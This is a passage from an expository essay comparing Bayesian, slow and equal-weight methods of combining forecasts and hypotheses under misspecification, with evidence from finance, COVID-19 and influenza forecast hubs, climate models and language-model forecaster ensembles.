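A very slow updater stays near its starting forecast for a long time, which helps only if that forecast was good. All three true chances are within the span, so a slow enough updater would eventually win in every case. But the traders valued each period 5 percent less than the one before, so the first 14 periods carried about half the total weight. An agent with a short horizon or an unreliable starting blend therefore has a reason to update quickly, even if it knows that all its hypotheses are false.

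Bottazzi and Giachini also let the two traders choose their updating speeds before trading. In the equilibria where neither trader randomised, one updated by Bayes' rule and the other chose the slowest speed available, a = 0.1. Each trader judged the choice by their own forecasts, and both expected to gain more from trading when they disagreed more, just as Alice and Bob expected to gain from their bet on the cake. The choice of a = 0.1 is therefore not evidence that slow updating is accurate.

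### No rule wins everywhere

Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani tested slow updating against Bayesian updating and two other alternatives. If we treat the two possible outcomes as heads and tails, the hypotheses again put the chance of heads at 30 and 80 percent. A short-memory Bayesian updates from the original weights each time, using only the last observation. A moving-average trader uses the average of the slow updater's last ten forecasts. These two traders, an ordinary Bayesian and a slow updater with a = 0.35 all started with equal wealth.

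| Chance of heads | Who kept the wealth |
|---|---|
| 60 percent on every toss | Moving average |
| 25 percent on every toss | Bayesian, slow updater and moving average |
| 75 percent after a head, 15 percent after a tail | Short-memory Bayesian |
| 15 percent after a head, 75 percent after a tail | Moving average |
| 35 percent after a head, 20 percent after a tail | Bayesian, slow updater and moving average |

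The moving average won in the first case because the slow updater's forecasts kept fluctuating around the truth, and averaging smoothed them out. When the true value was 25 percent, both hypotheses were too high. The three surviving traders all settled on the 30 percent hypothesis, while the short-memory Bayesian kept moving away from it.

The third case is the most damaging for slow updating. Heads tend to follow heads and tails tend to follow tails, but neither hypothesis allows for this pattern. The short-memory Bayesian forgets all but the last toss, so it gives heads a probability of 66 percent after a head and 41 percent after a tail. These forecasts imitate the pattern crudely, but their extra log loss is 0.11 nats per toss, compared with 0.19 for the best constant forecast. The short-memory trader held almost all the wealth after fewer than 100 tosses. In the fourth case, where heads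 tend to follow tails, relying on the last toss moved its forecasts in the wrong direction.

Massari's theorem covers any process, so here too a slow updater cannot lose everything to a Bayesian with the same list of hypotheses. The theorem does not cover other rivals. The short-memory Bayesian never gives either hypothesis less than 22 percent of the weight, so it protects the minority far more strongly than a slow updater does. But that protection helps it only when its forecasts happen to match the pattern in the data. Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that learning rules have no general ranking under misspecification, because the best one depends on how the hypotheses are wrong.

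Bottazzi and colleagues describe one rule that always survives if all the traders are equally patient. A trader treats the other traders' rules as hypotheses and applies Bayesian updating to them, and the trader's forecasts then become as accurate as those of the best rule in the market. They consider the rule a poor basis for a simple theory of prices, because the trader must know how everyone else learns.

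This objection is much weaker for a single agent choosing among its own rules, since it can run them all on the same data. The rules could include Bayesian updating, slow updating at several speeds, and guaranteed shares of several sizes. If the agent gave ten rules equal starting weight, its total log loss would exceed that of the best rule by at most 2.3 nats. It would not need to know in advance whether the truth is within the span or whether the best predictor will change. But it would be weighting the rules by performance, so a rule that guards against rare changes could lose nearly all its weight before the first change.

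## What forecasting practice shows about equal and performance-based weights

The largest share an agent can guarantee each of N hypotheses is 1/N, which gives them all equal weight regardless of track record. Forecasters have compared equal weights with performance-based weights for decades, and equal weights have often done better. This is weaker evidence for guaranteed shares than it appears, because equal weights can do better for two reasons. Every model may be wrong, as the argument for guaranteed shares assumes, or the forecasters may have too little data to estimate better weights. In the second case, they should return to performance weighting once they have more data.

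### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists call the success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the name comes from Stock and Watson, who in 2004 described a repeated finding that simple combinations of forecasts outperform sophisticated ones. This is puzzling because the sophisticated methods, much like stacking, choose the weights that would have minimised the combined forecast's past errors, and equal weights are among those they can choose.

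Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from a limited record. In 2016, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. Suppose two forecasters' errors average zero. A blend that gives the first forecaster a fixed weight w has a mean squared error of

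M(w) = w²a + (1 − w)²b + 2w(1 − w)c,

where a and b are the forecasters' own mean squared errors and c is the covariance between their errors. Now suppose the weight is an estimate that varies from one sample to another, independently of the new forecasts. The blend's mean squared error becomes

M(average weight) + (variance of the weight) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts).

Equal weights are fixed in advance, so they avoid the second term. If the estimated weight is right on average, equal weights therefore do better whenever the estimate's standard deviation is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half.

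For example, suppose the two forecasters make independent errors with typical sizes of 2 and 2.5. The best weight for the first is 61 percent. The table shows what happens if we fit the weight by least squares, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Past forecasts used to fit the weight | Mean squared error, fitted weight | Mean squared error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
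| 40 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited | 2.44 | 2.56 |

It takes about 22 past forecasts for the fitted weight to do as well as equal weights. The error from fitting grows quickly with the number of forecasters, because each additional forecaster adds another weight to fit. After 20 observations, fitting adds about 6 percent to the lowest possible error with two forecasters and 90 percent with ten, where there are nine weights to fit.

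*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, points out that this explanation works only if the best weights offer a small gain. In the example, they reduce the error by just 5 percent. The review cites work by Elliott showing that the possible gain is often too small to make up for the estimation error. If all the forecasters are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, there is no gain.

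Claeskens and colleagues add that when the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the blend can be biased even if every forecaster is unbiased, and it may be worse than one of its members. For anyone who still wants to estimate weights, Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations between forecasters and weighting each one by the inverse of its mean squared error. This gives up some accuracy in theory but leaves fewer quantities to estimate. It is also closer to ordinary performance weighting, because it scores each forecaster separately.

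The puzzle may also be overstated. Smith and Wallis re-examined one of Stock and Watson's examples and concluded that the advantage of equal weights had no practical significance. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests often fail to detect real differences between combination methods, which favours the simpler method. A study's finding that fitted weights did not significantly beat equal weights is therefore only weak evidence that equal weights are as good.

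### Telling noisy weights from misspecified models

If equal weights outperform fitted weights only because the fitted weights are noisy, their lead should shrink as the record gets longer. The lead should persist if the reason is that every model is wrong, though this second prediction depends on which performance weights we compare them with.

In the earlier coin example, the hypotheses put the chance of heads at 40 and 70 percent, and the true chance is 50 percent. Equal weights give a forecast of 55 percent, which adds 0.005 nats of log loss per toss, compared with 0.020 under Bayesian updating. Equal weights therefore stay ahead of Bayesian updating indefinitely, but they lose any lead over stacking as the record grows, because stacking approaches the best blend. They can keep that lead only if the best weights keep changing, so that weights fitted to the past are always out of date.

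| Why equal weights are ahead | Lead over Bayesian weights | Lead over weights fitted to the blend |
|---|---|---|
| The record is short, but one model is true | Disappears | Disappears |
| Every model is false, and the equal blend is closer to the truth than any of them | Persists | Disappears |
| The best weights keep changing | Can persist | Can persist |

The economists' puzzle is mostly about weights fitted to the combined forecast, so the fact that every economic model is false cannot explain it in the long run unless something also changes. Smith and Wallis's simulations illustrate this. In one design, which Claeskens and colleagues reuse with 30 observations, each value of a series depends on the previous two. One forecaster uses only the last value and the other uses only the one before it, so both are misspecified. Smith and Wallis still find that equal weights succeed because the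 fitted weights are noisy.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also describes an explanation by Hendry and Clements, who show that when all the models are misspecified and the variables behind them shift abruptly, methods that aim for the best weights may do worse than a simple average. This supports premise 1 of the argument for guaranteed shares, that the truth is missing from the list. But an agent facing such shifts could also use the fixed-share rule, which lets the weights change and needs only a small guaranteed share.

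The distinction matters because the argument for guaranteed shares is about hypotheses that have clearly predicted worse. Noise is a reason to keep a hypothesis whose record is too short to judge. After a million tosses, the record of the 70 percent hypothesis is not noisy, so only misspecification or the possibility of change could justify keeping it.

### Evidence from economics and finance

The best-known test in finance compares ways of dividing money between assets. Under the standard method, due to Harry Markowitz, the investor chooses the portfolio with the best balance between average return and variance. With 25 assets, the investor must estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. The equal rule puts 1/N of the money in each of N assets, which requires no estimates.

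*Optimal versus naive diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models, including the Markowitz method and several refinements of it, on seven sets of returns. Each portfolio was scored on data not used to set its weights. No model was consistently better than equal weighting on any of three measures: return relative to risk, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

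DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated how long a record the optimising methods would need to beat equal weights. Using figures based on the US stock market, they arrived at about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. This suggests that noise explains the advantage of equal weights, since the advantage ends once the record is long enough. No investor has a record that long, so the eventual end of the advantage matters little in practice. The result is still only an analogy for an agent with several hypotheses. Unlike a hypothesis, an asset can't be true or false, and one with poor returns can be worth holding because it reduces risk.

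Equal weighting has also done well elsewhere. An unpublished paper by Li reports that optimised portfolios significantly beat equal weighting in at most 10 percent of datasets, and that most optimised portfolios did worse overall. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a 2013 study of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which found "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weights.

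The HAR model forecasts a stock index's volatility from the previous day's volatility and the average volatility over the previous week and month. In *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model*, replacing the fitted weights with a simple average of the three made forecasts for the Dow Jones index much more accurate, at every horizon and in different periods. Noise is a less obvious explanation for this result, because there are only three weights to fit and daily data usually provide long records. Changes in the best weights over time could explain it, but so could a few days of extreme volatility, which can dominate a least-squares fit even when the record is long.

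Some recent methods do beat equal weights. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) used a language model to combine forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the simple average one year ahead, but the advantage shrank and often lost statistical significance at two years, where the experts' own forecasts were less accurate.

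Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, set weights using both past performance and the pattern of current forecasts. Their method pulls the weights towards values based on each forecaster's record and reduces the weight of any forecast far from the centre of the group. In the simplest version, if only distance from the centre counted, a forecast twice as far away as another would get a quarter of its weight. They tested the method on Walmart's product sales and on a survey of US economic forecasters. It outperformed benchmarks that used only the record or only the current forecasts, and it performed consistently well when the two had similar influence.

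Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlying forecaster may have valuable private information, and they use forecasters' track records partly to avoid discarding it. Even so, their method gives isolated forecasts less influence, and it improves on the benchmarks.

### COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemiologists compared the two kinds of weights during the pandemic. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined many research teams' weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead, for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes the hub's experiments with different ways of combining the forecasts.

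The main untrained ensemble took the median of all the models' forecasts. The trained ensemble selected the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

e^(−θ × score),

where a lower score is better. The constant θ controls how strongly the weights depend on the record, and setting it to zero makes them equal. Each week, Ray and colleagues used the value that would have made the ensemble most accurate over the same 12 weeks. The method therefore ranks the models by their individual records, as Bayesian updating does, but it uses the performance of the blend to decide how much the ranking should count.

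Ray and colleagues developed these methods on forecasts up to April 2021. They then settled the details and tested the ensembles on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, in the United States and in a similar European project covering 32 countries.

| Forecasts | More accurate on average |
|---|---|
| US cases and deaths during development | Trained ensemble |
| US deaths, May 2021 to March 2022 | Trained ensemble |
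| US cases, May 2021 to March 2022 | Equally weighted median |
| European cases and deaths, May 2021 to March 2022 | Equally weighted median |

For deaths, the trained ensemble could identify a few consistently good models, and it beat the equally weighted median nearly every week. Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow reported cases. Cases have no comparable early signal, and the models' ranking was much less stable. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and for a time it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave receded, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble had raised that model's weight just as the model's forecasts began to fail. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave. Over the whole test, the trained median's average score on US cases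 was about 2,390 points worse than the equally weighted median's.

A short record was probably not the main problem, because changing the length of the training period during development brought no strong or consistent improvement. Ray and colleagues also calculated in hindsight the best weights for each week and found only a weak relationship between one week and the next, which fits the explanation that the best weights keep changing. In Europe, selecting the ten best models also left many countries with very few forecasts, because about half of the models covered only a few countries.

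The hub also tested a cap on any single model's weight, which is closer to a guaranteed share. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues applied different caps to past forecasts. For cases, a cap of 20 or 30 percent made the trained ensemble much more accurate, mostly around the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 30 percent or more made little difference. A cap of 10 percent, which gives all ten models equal weight, did not help with either. The hub adopted a cap of 30 percent.

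Capping the leading model's weight at 30 percent guarantees the other models at least 70 percent of the weight between them, so this result supports premises 3 and 4, that one model can gain too much influence and that its errors then go uncorrected. But Ray and colleagues analysed the cap after seeing the data. The cap also protects only models already among the ten best. The ensemble had excluded the models with the worst records, which are the ones a guaranteed share is meant to protect.

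### What a median does to a minority

The success of the equally weighted median is weaker evidence for guaranteed shares than it seems, because a median, unlike a mean, counts an extreme forecast only as one more on the high or low side. Suppose five models forecast 90, 100, 110, 120 and 1,000 cases. The mean is 284, but it would be 105 without the last model. The median is 110, and it would still be 110 if the last model forecast 10,000.

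The median limits the influence of an extreme forecast. This is useful when the forecast comes from a software error, which happened several times at the hub, but a drawback when one model is right about a new wave and the others are not. The equally weighted mean gives each model a proportional share of influence. It was usually less accurate than the median, often by a large margin, and its average score on European deaths was about 666 points worse. The equal-weight method that did best in this comparison therefore gave isolated forecasts the least influence.

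### Influenza and the length of the record

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, applied the hub's method to forecasts of US influenza hospital admissions over three seasons, with at least 26 models in each. They trained the weights on the previous two, four or six weeks. No model could have more than 30 percent of the weight. The table gives the score of each trained median divided by that of the equally weighted median, so a value below 1 means training helped.

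| Season and level | Two weeks | Four weeks | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, states | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2023–24, states | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2024–25, states | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2022–23, national | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2023–24, national | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 2024–25, national | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

The ratios fall from left to right in only one row, and in three rows the two-week record gave the best result. If noise were the only problem, the ratios should fall in every row. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short records did well in 2024–25 because admissions had several peaks and changed quickly. A longer record reduces noise, but it also contains more out-of-date information. The test has limited power because even six weeks is a very short record. The researchers could not carry the weights over from one year to the next because the teams' models changed.

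Performance weighting did fairly well overall. The two-week median beat equal weights in four of the six rows. When ensembles based on weighted means are included, training helped in 23 of 36 comparisons. But no method was best every time, and a forecaster would have had to choose one in advance. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, for example, the trained means scored 2.3 to 3.6 times worse than the equally weighted median. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equally weighted median may remain preferable until one trained method proves more consistent. They also suggest trying methods that start from equal weights and adjust them gradually.

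### One vote per climate model

Choosing weights is harder for climate scientists because they cannot yet score projections for the end of the century. They can check how well each model reproduces the climate observed so far, but they disagree about whether to weight models by that performance or equally.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) proposed weighting models by both performance and independence in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Weighting by independence addresses near-copies, which gain extra weight when each model gets one vote, as they did under bargaining and guaranteed shares. Equal weights are therefore not neutral when research groups borrow from one another.

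Knutti and colleagues examined projections of Arctic sea ice and temperature. A model that has far too much ice today will probably melt it too late, so its present error directly affects its forecast. They conclude that, for some questions, it is meaningless to treat all models equally. This is a good case for performance weighting because the link between past and future errors has a physical basis. Without such a link, a good fit to the past may be little help in deciding which projection to trust, as with the two river models that differed only about unprecedented floods.

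Knutti and colleagues checked the reliability of their weights with a perfect-model test, which treats one model's output as if it were the real climate. Researchers weight the other models by how well they match that model's past, then check how well the weighted blend predicts its future. This lets them test the weights without future observations, but the model standing in for the real climate always comes from the same family as the others, so the test cannot reveal a mistake that all climate models share. It therefore offers little help with a misspecified prior.

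### Ensembles of language models

Language models can forecast thousands of questions, so their records can be much longer than those from a flu season. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared equal and learned weights for 70 language-model forecasters. They arranged the forecasters in 16 overlapping groups and looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the best model in the group. The forecasters in each group had all answered the same set of about 1,000 to 3,000 yes-or-no questions. The researchers used half of these questions to fit the weights and half to test them. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

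| Result for 1,121 pairs | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least as accurate as the best model in the group | 28.1 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Within 5 percent of the best model's score | 65.1 percent | 30.8 percent |
| At least as accurate as both members of the pair | 95.7 percent | 65.7 percent |

These results fit the noise explanation well, since performance weights should outperform equal weights when there are only two weights to estimate and at least 500 questions to learn from. Bhide and colleagues had only 20 counties in the experiment with programs written by a language model, and the choice of weights made little difference.

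Two features of the design favour the learned weights. First, Peng and colleagues divided the questions at random instead of by date, so the test questions came from the same period as the training questions. The weights were therefore not tested on a change in which model was best, the main difficulty in forecasting COVID-19 cases. Second, the weights did not have to add up to one. If both models forecast 60 percent and each has a weight of 0.45, the combined forecast is 54 percent, so the method can correct overconfidence as well as choose between models. Peng and colleagues report that such corrections to individual models do not generally explain the gains, but equal weights could not make them.

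*ForecastGym* (2026) reports a less favourable result for blending. The Brier score was 0.219 for the mean of four language models, 0.215 for their median and 0.217 for the best single model. Equal weights therefore did about as well as the best model, which a forecaster could have identified with certainty only in hindsight. But a prediction market did much better, with a score of 0.176. Both blends of the models and the market scored worse than the market alone, at 0.189 when the models had half the weight and 0.179 when they had 20 percent.

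These figures imply, by the formula for the squared error of an average, that giving the models any share, however small, would not have improved on the market. The models' forecasts were less accurate than the market's, and their errors did not offset the market's errors. A 20 percent share raised the error by only 0.003.
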